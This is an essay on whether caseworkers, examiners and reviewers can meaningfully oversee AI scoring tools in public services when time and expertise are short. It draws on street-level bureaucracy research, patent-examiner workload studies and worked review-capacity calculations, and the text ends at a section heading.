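# Human oversight of AI when deployers lack time and expertise

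## What human oversight is and what it assumes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person watches an AI system while it is in use, judges its output, and can change or stop the result. Governments rely on it heavily, and many laws and policies allow AI in decisions about welfare, policing, hiring or medical care only if a person keeps some control over the outcome. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents on the subject and describes the reasoning behind them, which is that the agency gets the consistency of a machine while a person protects the public from the machine's mistakes.

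In an invented example, a county benefits office has six caseworkers and more claims than they can investigate. It buys a tool that scores each claim by how likely it is to be wrong or fraudulent. The tool flags any claim that scores above a threshold and sends it to a caseworker, who can allow the payment, stop it, or ask the claimant for documents. One flagged claim comes from a cleaner with two employers. Her pay varies from week to week, which raises the claim's score, although such variation is normal in her line of work.

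The company that built the tool is the developer. The office is the deployer, because it uses the tool under its own authority and employs the people who check the flags. The caseworker is the overseer. The cleaner is the person affected, and she may not know that the tool exists. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* also applies that term to a body that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name, so one organisation can be both provider and deployer.

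Real offices work in much the same way. New Zealand's state accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), trained its own model to search medical notes and transcripts of check-in conversations for people whose weekly payments ACC might suspend. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) reported in November that staff had reviewed 2,117 of the model's flagged claims since June. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a state benefit, before paying them, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. An employee then examines those rated high-risk. The DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) calls this human step "the ultimate safeguard".

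### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce, to a sufficient degree, the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it. A caseworker who happens to notice a strange flag while looking for something else is not performing oversight in this sense, even if noticing it helps the person affected.

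Researchers disagree about how broadly to define oversight. Gaube and colleagues include the work of a developer who tracks the system's behaviour over weeks and retrains it, and of a compliance officer who enforces legal duties. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, closer to the caseworker's role: supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system's behaviour or its outcomes. It treats engineering decisions and monitoring system performance as separate jobs, even when the same person does them. Lawmakers also mostly have the caseworker's role in mind.

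Overseeing a decision requires more than taking part in it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. The definition doesn't require the person to be effective, so that it can cover laws that put people in this position without making sure they can do the work. A caseworker who stops every payment the tool flags, without opening a file, is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. An office may also want a person there for reasons that have little to do with catching errors, such as giving claimants a justification, treating them with dignity, having someone who answers for the result, or slowing the process down.

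Review after a complaint is different again. Suppose the office stops the cleaner's money, and another official reopens the file only because she objects. That review covers only her claim, and by then she may have missed her rent. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on real-time oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because it lets a person step in before the output takes effect. The line between real-time oversight and review after a complaint is not perfectly sharp. If the office lets claimants contest a decision before carrying it out, Crootof and colleagues would arguably count the official who hears them as a human in the loop.

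Neither the caseworker nor the complaints official gets to question whether the county should have bought the tool. Green uses "human oversight" to mean only human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, and separates it from democratic control through bodies such as people's councils and public task forces. He wants regulators to rely mainly on what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing both the tool and the human checks it plans, with evidence that the checks work, and could not start using the tool until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Without such a process, a very good caseworker may spend years correcting the errors, one claim at a time, of a tool the public would have rejected at a hearing.

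### A gate or a switch

People often describe a human overseer as "in" or "on" the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead classifies her involvement by its causal role in the decision. Her involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and corrective if it would produce one anyway but she could have prevented or changed it.

The county could require a caseworker to sign before any payment stops, or it could let the software stop the payment three days after the flag unless a caseworker steps in. The screen might look the same under both rules. But if the caseworker is off sick for a week, claims wait undecided under the sign-off rule, while the three-day rule leaves people without their money. A staff shortage therefore shows up as a backlog under the first rule, but may go unnoticed under the second until claimants start to phone.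 Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation places these two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as if the machine had gained only a little more authority. They argue that the human role changes in kind at that point.

A person may be a gate for one decision but not another. The caseworker may be a gate for stopping payments, but she plays no part in choosing whom the office investigates, because the score determines which claims reach her. If a supervisor reads a month of results and has the threshold changed, that is also corrective involvement on Baum and Laux's account, but it alters only later decisions and does nothing for people whose payments the office has already stopped.

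Baum and Laux go further and claim that oversight proper is always corrective. They see an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Merely holding up the process until one clicks "approve" does not qualify. Approving a case without examining it is a token review, or rubber-stamping, and data protection law has its own test for telling this from a real decision. A prepared overseer is useful even when she leaves a sound output unchanged, because she would have caught a bad one.

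This strict usage helps in working out what a signature is worth, but it is awkward in everyday language. The DWP's "ultimate safeguard" is a gate, yet in an office of six, the caseworker who signs is probably also the only person in a position to notice that the tool has started flagging everyone with two employers. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but treat the combination as a design problem, because someone who helps to run a process has less distance from it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level or showing the signer where her judgments differ from an independent benchmark. It therefore seems reasonable to call the signing caseworker an overseer as long as her job really includes judging the tool's output.

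### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person needs more than the right position to be effective at oversight. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they give four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably. Causal power means that there is an action that would avert the harm, and self-control means that she can carry it out. Epistemic access means that she knows the harm is coming and which action would prevent it. Fitting intentions means that she wants to prevent it. The EDPS restates these conditions more plainly as means to intervene, agency, access to the relevant information, and intentions that fit the role.

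An overseer's ability to intervene depends on both the software and their authority. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace that by default ignores what the person does. A button marked "dismiss flag" is a pseudo-option if the payment system has already cancelled the month's transfer, or if a manager reinstates every flag that a caseworker dismisses. The office therefore has to give the caseworker authority to release money despite the score, and enough time to do so before the payment run. She also needs someone to report problems to, because dismissing the cleaner's flag does not change the threshold. The power an overseer needs varies with the setting. A factory robot might need an emergency stop. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard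 the output and report problems to the provider.

Access to information means knowing enough about the situation to choose well. In the cleaner's case, the caseworker needs to know why the tool flagged the claim, which records it used, what kinds of claim it tends to get wrong, and what will happen if she stops the money. Gaube and colleagues divide the task into three steps: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. An office can fail at any of these. The cleaner's payslips might be in a database that the caseworker cannot open, or on page nine of a file that she has two minutes to read. Or she might see the uneven wages and take them for a sign of fraud, because nobody told her that the tool handles such wages badly and because its score has already swayed her (automation bias). More time would help her find the payslips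 in the file, but she would still need the warning about uneven wages, which probably has to come from the developer.

Of the conditions for oversight, agency differs most in meaning between the two sources. Sterz and colleagues write about self-control, which they define as the ability to choose any course of action in the situation and follow through. Exhaustion can take it away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Speed alone does not, so on their view a worker who hits a stop button by reflex still acts with self-control. The EDPS, writing about agency, is more concerned with the employer. An operator who fears trouble for overriding the system may never do so, even if she has every control she needs. To deal with both problems, an office needs workloads and hours that let people concentrate, and managers who will back a reasoned override even when the score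 later turns out to have been right.

An overseer has suitable intentions when she means to reduce risks and gives due weight to the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues mention the extreme case of a racist who supervises an admissions tool and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary role conflict is probably more common. Their example is a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also correct unfairness in the tool that ranks them. The benefits office creates the same conflict if it judges caseworkers by money saved and also expects them to protect claimants from having their benefits wrongly stopped. Having to explain her decisions may make a caseworker more careful, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the tool, agreeing with it becomes easier. The office needs to tell caseworkers that protecting claimants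 is part of their job and give them working time for it.

The conditions also affect who is to blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she had the causal power, knowledge and self-control to affect it. They therefore equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, a caseworker who had no chance to learn what was wrong with a flag is not morally responsible for missing the problem, even though her name is on the decision. A deployer that knew about the caseload and could have reduced it may well be morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility can work differently. The EDPS does not want individual operators to carry sole responsibility for meeting the conditions.

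None of this yields a caseload figure. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting needs. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. That is closer to what the cleaner cares about, but it is hard to measure because one has to know what would have happened without the overseer. An inspector can check the four conditions before anyone comes to harm, by looking at minutes per claim, permissions, and what the developer told the office about errors.

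A policy that permits a tool on condition of human oversight assumes that people can oversee it, and Green criticizes such policies for leaving this assumption unexamined. In the county office, the assumption holds only if caseworkers have enough time, knowledge and authority, none of which the tool supplies. The office bought the tool because its caseworkers had too little time to check claims, but checking the tool's flags also takes their time. What happens to the safeguard, and to people like the cleaner, when a deployer cannot give its overseers what they need? And who should have made sure that they had it: the developer, who is best placed to know how the tool fails, the office that sets the workload, or the lawmakers who allowed the tool because someone would be watching it?

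## Discretion and overload in frontline public work

Public offices were short of staff and time long before they bought scoring tools, and researchers have studied for decades how their employees cope. Much of that research starts from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980, expanded 2010) by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. The book is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and other public employees who deal with people directly and have a say in what happens to them. Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats; they are also called frontline workers. The caseworker in the county benefits office is one of them, and checking the tool's flags adds to the job Lipsky described.

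### How routines become policy

Lipsky begins with discretion, a worker's freedom to choose among permitted courses of action in a particular case. A police officer, for example, decides whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Lipsky thinks agencies cannot remove much of this freedom, partly because the situations are too complicated for written instructions and partly because people want officials to respond to what is unusual about their case. Adding rules may not reduce discretion. The welfare regulations of his day were so long, and changed so often, that workers could follow only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest.

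Boston's housing authority struggled to take discretion away from its staff. In December 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, it adopted a rule to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees disliked sending applicants to projects where the applicants did not want to live, and worried most about the elderly white tenants whom the authority had traditionally favoured. Staff told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other applicants' files went missing. The office had too many applications for anyone to supervise the staff properly, and the integration plan failed.

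Frontline workers' discretion matters more because they lack the time to use it well. Lipsky lists five conditions they usually face. They never have enough resources for what they must do, and demand grows as the service expands. The agency's goals are vague or contradict each other, nobody can easily measure whether a worker has achieved them, and most clients have nowhere else to go, so their dissatisfaction has little effect. Lawyers in legal services offices for the poor had 80 to 100 clients each but were actively working for only about a dozen. In one criminal court, an observer found that judges dealt with 72 percent of cases in a minute or less.

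Hiring more people does not necessarily reduce overload. Lipsky compares public services to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane attracted enough drivers to restore the congestion. When Boston opened small city halls in its neighbourhoods, service requests made through complaints rose by a third. A benefits office that hires a seventh caseworker may therefore receive more claims and have no more time for each one.

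Conflicting goals make it hard to say what a worker should drop when she runs out of time. Legislators often leave disputes about a programme's purpose to the agency, which in practice means leaving them to its staff. It may be unclear, for example, whether a welfare office is there to support people's incomes or to get them off benefits. The caseworker has to pay claimants promptly and also stop wrong payments. She is supposed to treat every claim on its merits and still get through all of them. Lipsky considers this conflict between individual attention and mass processing the basic dilemma of the work.

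Lipsky believes most workers who say they are doing the best they can. Since nobody can do the job as described, they settle on a version they can do. They limit demand, stretch resources, lower their idea of what the job requires, and come to see some clients as less deserving or beyond help. Lipsky cites Carl Hosticka's observations of two legal services offices, where lawyers ran interviews from a standard form. In an average interview of 35 minutes, they interrupted the client 10.4 times, and the client interrupted them 3.8 times. Because the lawyers asked mainly what the form asked, they seldom learned anything that would have shown a case to be unusual, which confirmed their belief that most cases were alike. A caseworker who opens only the pay records behind a score could confirm flags in the same way, since all she would find there is uneven wages.

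Across an agency, such habits determine who gets what. Lipsky argues that workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". The county may have a written policy that a person examines every flag, but how that policy affects the cleaner depends on how the caseworker usually handles flags late in the week.

In 1980, Lipsky listed rubber-stamping among the ways workers save time and energy. He used the word to mean accepting somebody else's judgment so as not to need one's own. He also mentioned judges who informally left sentencing decisions to probation officers, and doctors who left dosages to ward attendants. These judges and doctors relied on colleagues, and Lipsky did not think society was ready to leave decisions about people to machines. But a risk score can replace the probation officer's recommendation without changing the judge's reasons for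 accepting it.

Lipsky acknowledges that his account applies only under the working conditions he describes. Lawyers with four or five cases at a time would behave differently, and an officer on traffic duty has little discretion. He also generalises across very different jobs and warns readers that they will notice exceptions. The book is probably more useful for predicting whether an overloaded office will take shortcuts than for predicting which ones.

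### Coping and the public service gap

Lipsky used "coping" for attitudes as well as habits, but later researchers narrowed the term. *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015), a review of studies from 1981 to 2014, defines coping as the behaviour frontline workers use, when dealing with clients, to master, tolerate or reduce the demands and conflicts they face every day. This definition excludes attitudes, so a low opinion of claimants counts as coping only if it changes how a worker treats them.

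They sort coping into three families: moving towards clients, moving away from them and moving against them. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, an account of the project in the EU's research database, gives an example of each. A social worker moves towards her clients when she puts in a lot of overtime for them. An official who says the office is very busy and asks people to come back tomorrow is moving away from clients, because he avoids any meaningful contact. A teacher under stress who bans phones and sends every offender to the office is moving against them, by confronting them. In the county office, a caseworker could stay late to read the flagged files, approve the flags without reading the files, or make everyone with a flag bring in a year of payslips. The last option would shift the checking onto people like the cleaner.

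The review is somewhat encouraging because workers often moved towards clients even under stress. CORDIS makes the stronger claim that most workers do, which is hard to establish from a review of published studies because the result depends on which workers and behaviours researchers chose to study. There is also a limit to how much overtime workers can do. A worker who bends a rule or stays late for one client may have less time or energy for the next, which fits Lipsky's observation that workers do for some clients what they cannot do for all.

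An update, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), covers 165 studies and adds a fourth family, moving with clients, in which workers deliberately involve people in the service, such as by working out a solution together. It also finds that most coping behaviours are linked to features of the organisation and its environment, and that most have no link to the personal factors researchers often emphasise. If these links are causal, lowering caseloads would change coping behaviour more than replacing careless caseworkers with conscientious ones.

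Hupe and Buffat (2014), in *A Public Service Gap*, propose a way to compare offices with different pressures. The gap is the difference between the demands on frontline workers and the resources they get. For an overseer, the demands are to examine each output, understand it and correct it if necessary, along with everything else in her job. Her training counts as a resource, as does most of what she needs to meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, such as time and authority.

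Two offices can use the same tool under the same legal duty and still have very different gaps. A legislature can widen the gap for every office by requiring human review without funding it. A tool may also narrow the gap if it takes over some of the work, such as sorting claims, and produces few enough flags that checking them takes less time than the sorting did. Hupe and Buffat call their idea a heuristic. It doesn't give a single number, because nobody can subtract hours of training from minutes per claim, but it directs attention to both sides of the gap when an agency announces a new safeguard.

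### Workload and unequal treatment

Lipsky expected overloaded workers to discriminate even if they had no particular prejudice, because favouring some clients is one way of coping with the workload. Testing this requires experiments that change only the workload, and these are rare. Thomann, James and Deruelle's systematic review of the wider subject, *Interventions to reduce bureaucratic discrimination*, found only 53 behavioural studies. Andersen and Guul (2019), in *Reducing Minority Discrimination at the Front Line*, ran four experiments with Danish school teachers, most of whom had a Danish or other Western background.

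In one experiment, 890 teachers read about a boy with social and emotional difficulties who was about to join the sixth grade. He was randomly named either Mathias or Yousef. His parents were described either as an engineer and a nurse or as having a lower social status. The teachers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it would be wise to take him into their own class, and their agreement was about 0.24 points lower when he was named Yousef. The parents' status made no significant difference, so the teachers seem to have reacted to the ethnicity his name suggested.

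The same survey asked whether it would be wise to move more pupils like Anders, or like Ahmed, from special needs classes into ordinary ones. The name made practically no difference (0.02 points) to the answers. Because such a policy would not have directly affected the teachers' own work, Andersen and Guul take the contrast as a sign that workload matters. The contrast is suggestive, but the questions also differ in other ways. For instance, Anders and Ahmed have ADHD, and the teachers were judging a general policy rather than a particular boy.

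Another experiment asked 258 teachers how willing they were to take in a student named Ahmed. Some read that a co-teacher would come with him for eight hours a week, which raised their willingness by 0.36 standard deviations, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Others read that the principal would monitor their test results closely, which did not make them more willing. The experiment shows that teachers respond to resources, but it does not measure discrimination because every version was about Ahmed.

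In the remaining experiment, the researchers changed the teachers' actual work by randomly assigning some classes resources for two additional reading and writing lessons, with paid time to prepare them. This gave the teachers more time to cover the same curriculum with the same pupils, though they did not necessarily work fewer hours. An overseer with many flags to review is short of time in much the same sense. Towards the end of the period, the teachers judged another imaginary newcomer, whose family lived on benefits and had a history of alcohol-related violence.

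Yousef scored 0.85 points lower than Mathias among teachers without the extra lessons, and about 0.14 points lower among teachers with them. The gap was smaller in the second group because Yousef's average was higher (3.1 against 2.6) and Mathias's was lower (3.2 against 3.5), although the difference for Mathias may be due to chance.

The study has limitations. Only 161 of the 196 teachers answered, and response rates differed between groups. Among teachers without extra lessons who read about Yousef, 67 percent responded, compared with 84 to 90 percent in the other groups. The teachers who answered were similar across groups in age, sex, education and earnings, which makes a distortion less likely but does not rule it out. The newcomer was imaginary, and the study did not measure whether the teachers felt less pressed. Andersen and Guul also suspect that the effect might fade if people got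 used to the additional time.

Even so, this is unusually direct support for Lipsky's idea that unequal treatment depends on how an organisation distributes work. Teachers with less time seem to have relied more on a boy's name, which told them very little about him. A caseworker who is short of time has a risk score that her office has told her to take seriously.

### Where computers moved discretion

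The workers in Lipsky's book gathered the information about each case themselves, and much of their power came from deciding what to do with it. In 2002 two Dutch scholars, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, argued that computers were moving discretion from frontline workers to the people who design the systems. They called the end result a system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides individual cases and the people who turn the law into code make the important choices. The county office has moved partway toward this. The people who chose the facts used in the score and set the threshold will never meet the cleaner, but they probably affect her chance of being investigated more than the caseworker does.

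In 2015, Aurélien Buffat described a dispute over how automation affects frontline workers' discretion. According to the curtailment view, automation takes decisions away from these workers, while according to the enablement view, it gives them better information for decisions they still make. Buffat thought proponents of the curtailment view had mostly assumed the loss of discretion without demonstrating it, and that their argument applied better to agencies with standard transactions than to schools, police forces or welfare departments.

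In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) find evidence for both views, depending on the task. They think AI reduces discretion in routine work and can improve judgment in complex cases. They propose that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation. In an earlier paper, *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024), they had called Bovens and Zouridis's concern "understandable but imprecise" and predicted that automating simple tasks would free staff for tasks that need human judgment.

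One of Goldsmith and Yang's examples is SALER, a system that looks for financial irregularities in public procurement in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point and are free to override them. This counts as enablement in the sense that staff are allowed to use their own judgment, but Lipsky's account raises the question of whether they have time to do so. Goldsmith and Yang offer a conceptual argument with selected cases, and the prediction about freed time may not hold, because an office that saves ten hours a week on sorting may receive ten hours of other work.

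They also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar of subsidy allocation in the Netherlands, where a computer system recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they used. An auditor in the county office would face the same problem, because a log of approved flags looks identical whether the caseworker read every file or none.

Both sides of the dispute may be right about her. She no longer chooses whom to investigate, but she has formal discretion over every claim that reaches her screen. How much of that discretion she can exercise depends on the size of the public service gap.

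### Oversight as one more task

If frontline workers ration everything else, they will probably ration oversight too. Reviewing flags adds to a workload they already cannot finish, and it is likely to be a low priority because the claimant is usually not in the room and neglected reviews are hard to detect. A manager will notice a backlog of unpaid claims within days, but an unread file may never be noticed. Patent examiners, who also work mostly from documents, grant more applications when they have less time for each. Staff using Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people seldom changed the category that the computer proposed.

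Caseworkers can ration their attention sensibly. Suppose the tool is almost always right about duplicate bank accounts and often wrong about uneven wages. A caseworker who passes the bank account flags quickly and spends her time on the wage flags protects claimants better than one who gives every flag four minutes. But a caseworker who does not know where the tool goes wrong will probably save time where that is easiest, for example by skimming the cleaner's thick file with its two sets of payslips.

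One weakness of this inference is that researchers on frontline work have mostly studied services to clients and very rarely the supervision of machines, so some of their findings may not carry over. The workers whom Tummers and colleagues describe as moving towards clients were dealing with people, often face to face. Someone who sees only a name on a flagged claim may be less willing to work overtime for that person. *The Impact of Workload on Service Time* (2026) points out that most research on coping with workload concerns jobs with considerable discretion and neglects standardised services. Checking flags on a fixed screen may be closer to a standardised service.

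The office also has more control over how many flags it must review than a school or an emergency room has over who turns up. It could in principle raise the threshold for flagging until its six caseworkers can read every flagged file. Managers may not want to do this, because more wrong payments would go undetected, but the overload would then be partly their choice. A caseworker also may not treat a score as she would treat a colleague's opinion. She may trust it more because it seems impartial, or less because it comes without an explanation, and we cannot learn which from studies of teachers and lawyers.

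## Lack of time: how much checking a caseload allows

Review capacity is the number of cases a deployer's overseers can properly check in a given time. An office can estimate it by dividing the hours its overseers have for checking by the time one proper check takes. The estimate does not depend on the tool's accuracy, so the county benefits office could have made a rough one before it bought anything.

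Suppose one of its caseworkers has 420 minutes a day and the tool sends her 60 files a day, which gives her 7 minutes for each. A full check, in which she opens the pay records, reads the letters and perhaps phones an employer, takes 25 minutes. If she does nothing else all day, she can fully check about 17 files, or 28 percent. She has to accept the tool's output for the other 43.

Suppose also that 5 percent of the outputs are wrong, or three a day, and that a full check finds 80 percent of the errors in the files she checks. If she picks her 17 files at random, she catches about 0.7 errors a day (3 × 0.28 × 0.8). The other 2.3 reach claimants, which over 220 working days comes to about 500 wrong decisions from one caseworker. Checking every file would take 1,500 minutes a day, the work of about 3.6 people, and would still miss three errors a week. If all six caseworkers had the same load,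 the office would need more than 21 people to check every file.

She could instead give every file 7 minutes. Full checks of randomly chosen files find 22 percent of all the errors, so the short checks are better only if they find more than that. They might if most errors are visible on the first screen, like a mistyped account number. But nothing looks wrong with the cleaner's flag until someone compares two sets of payslips, and spending 7 minutes on each of 60 such files may turn up almost nothing. An office that uses short checks can truthfully report that it reviews every flag, yet it may catch fewer errors than one that fully checks 28 percent of them.

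These invented figures leave out the caseworker's phone calls and meetings, the possibility that practice may make her faster, and the fact that she will sometimes override a correct output. But 60 checks of 25 minutes each would take 25 hours, and no amount of training or diligence would fit them into a seven-hour day.

### When a check is worth the time

Even an office with plenty of staff would have reason to skip some checks. A check pays when

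p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss that finding it avoids, and c is the cost of the time. Say that 25 minutes of a caseworker's time cost $15, and that a wrongly stopped payment costs the claimant $600 in late fees, borrowing and missed rent. With the error and detection rates above, a check has an expected benefit of $24 (0.05 × 0.8 × $600), so it is worth making. It stops being worth making once the error rate falls below about 3.1 percent.

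In an overloaded office, the cost of a check, c, includes more than wages, because the caseworker could have spent those 25 minutes on someone who is still waiting for a first payment. If the delay costs that person more than $9, the check is no longer worth doing, even though the tool has not improved and the caseworker is just as conscientious.

The same rule explains why checking falls as systems improve. An office might have enough staff to check all 60 files fully, so that only 0.6 errors a day get past it. If the developer then improves the tool until only 3 percent of its outputs are wrong, a check has an expected benefit of $14.40, slightly less than it costs, and an office that follows the rule stops checking. All 1.8 errors a day then reach claimants, three times as many as with the worse tool. The office saves $900 a day in staff time and claimants lose an additional $720, so total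 costs fall, but the improvement leaves claimants worse off unless the office compensates them.

An office that stops checking also stops learning what p is. If more people in the county take second jobs and the tool's error rate rises to 8 percent, the office won't notice. The rule counts the errors that checks correct but not what the office learns from checking, so it undervalues at least some checks.

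The calculation so far counts the claimant's full $600 loss, but the caseworker does not bear that loss when she misses an error. Suppose she minds missing an error as much as losing $60, because it could bring a complaint or a reprimand, and she values her time as her employer does. On self-interest alone, she would check a file only if she thought the chance of an error was above 31 percent. For any file between 3 and 31 percent, the claimant would want a check that she has no selfish reason to make. She may well make it out of concern for the claimant, as many frontline workers do, though performance targets can discourage her. Her employer may have even less reason to want the check, because a wrongly stopped payment that nobody contests appears as a saving in its accounts.

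There is some evidence that people respond to the terms of this calculation, even though caseworkers do not work it out explicitly. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, by the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026), cites a Stanford analysis of when explanations stop people from relying too much on an AI system. Explanations helped mainly when using them was easier than doing the task unaided and when people had a real incentive to look closely, that is, when c was low and the reviewer had a personal stake. In his own research, Spatola found that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. If so, d also falls when checks become rare, separately from any automation bias during a check.

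### What reviewers drop when time is short

The best evidence on shortened review comes from the US Patent Office, which allots its examiners a set number of hours for each application, depending on the field of technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allotted time by roughly 10 to 15 percent. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tracks individual examiners through these cuts, using data on more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promotion does not bring an examiner better inventions.

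Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer rejections for obviousness, and granted more patents. Obviousness rejections are especially slow because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step. Between the lowest and highest grades in the study, the time per application falls by about half, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the grant rate rises by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The inventions that examiners approved after a promotion were also less likely to receive patents from the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Many of the additional patents were therefore probably mistakes.

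The examiners' mistakes were in favor of granting patents because US law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who cannot find and write up a ground for rejection in the time available has to grant the patent. A caseworker who runs out of time before she finds a reason to dismiss a flag will probably let the payment stop. An office that cannot do enough checking can still choose who bears the errors. If payments continued until somebody had documented a reason to stop them, the same shortage of time would produce overpayments instead.

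A promotion may change more about an examiner than the time she has for each application, so Frakes and Wasserman also looked at a 2010 reform in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020). The reform gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the quality of the drug patents they studied improved. These were "secondary" patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes the drug. After a promotion, the share of them that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. Patents on active ingredients showed no such effect, probably because a chemical structure is easier to search for. Lack of time seems to do most harm where the check is difficult, as it would be for a cleaner with two employers. Examiners spend 19 hours on an average application, so even an allowance that sounds generous may not be enough.

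In 2001 the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that so few patents reach a court that it may be cheaper to let judges deal with the bad ones than to examine every application more carefully. Frakes and Wasserman estimated the effect of giving examiners 50 percent more time for secondary drug patents. They found that the savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the cost of the extra time, and that one year of more careful reviews would bring generic drugs to market earlier by a combined 16.9 years. They leave open whether the reform would be worthwhile overall, because earlier competition might discourage companies from developing new drugs. Lemley's argument applies to benefits only if claimants can contest a wrong decision before it does much damage, which is no longer possible once they have missed a rent payment.

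Insurance provides a more extreme case. In 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, in a remark repeated in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

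One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she spent 140 hours that month on nothing else, she had a little over 8 seconds for each claim. This is enough to conclude that she did not read the files, without knowing what she was thinking or trusting the 1.2-second average. Review capacity is most useful to outsiders in cases like this, where it can show that a review did not take place, though it cannot prove that a review was good.

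Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, later sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, a medical publication, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. The complaint repeats the 1.2-second figure as an allegation and adds no independent finding about how the doctors worked, so the company's own records remain the stronger evidence.

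### More files and longer files

The county office set its own flagging threshold, but it cannot control how many people write to it or how much they write. Language models have made it easier to send requests and to write long ones. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. It collects 84 potential cases from 11 jurisdictions. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and a news outlet or another outside source did so in the rest. In nearly all the cases, a person used AI to write a text and then submitted it in the ordinary way.

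Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55 percent more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-written claims. Some submissions to these courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues classed 90 percent of their cases as involving more complex requests, 60 percent as involving more requests, and half as involving both.

More submissions add to the number of files, while longer letters make each file slower to check. If the caseworker's 60 files became 93, an increase of 55 percent, she could still fully check 17 a day, but only 18 percent of the total. If longer letters also raised the time for a full check from 25 to 40 minutes, she could check 10 or 11 files, about 11 percent, and would catch about one error in eleven. A cap on the number of submissions per person would do little about the longer letters.

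Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of it AI has caused. They included a case only if somebody had publicly blamed AI, only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. They describe the effects so far as moderate and expect governments to cope. However, the quickest way to cope is to make applying harder again through fees or in-person appointments. This would restore some review capacity, but mostly by deterring people who are poor or uncomfortable with computers, including people the service exists to help.

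Easier appeals may also give the office more reason to check before it stops a payment. If the cleaner can produce a competent objection in ten minutes, the office is more likely to have to deal with its mistake, and so bears more of the loss from not catching it earlier. But the office would also have less time to check, because it would have to handle all the other objections.

In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded with AI tools of their own, for instance to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. Only a machine may be able to keep up with the volume. The DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* processes about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day and flags people who may need urgent help. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 120 people working seven hours a day. For a claimant in distress, having a letter scanned by a fallible tool is probably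 better than having it wait in a queue. But staff then have to check the flags, and letters the scanner wrongly passes over are hard to find without reading the whole pile.

### Summaries that arrive before the file

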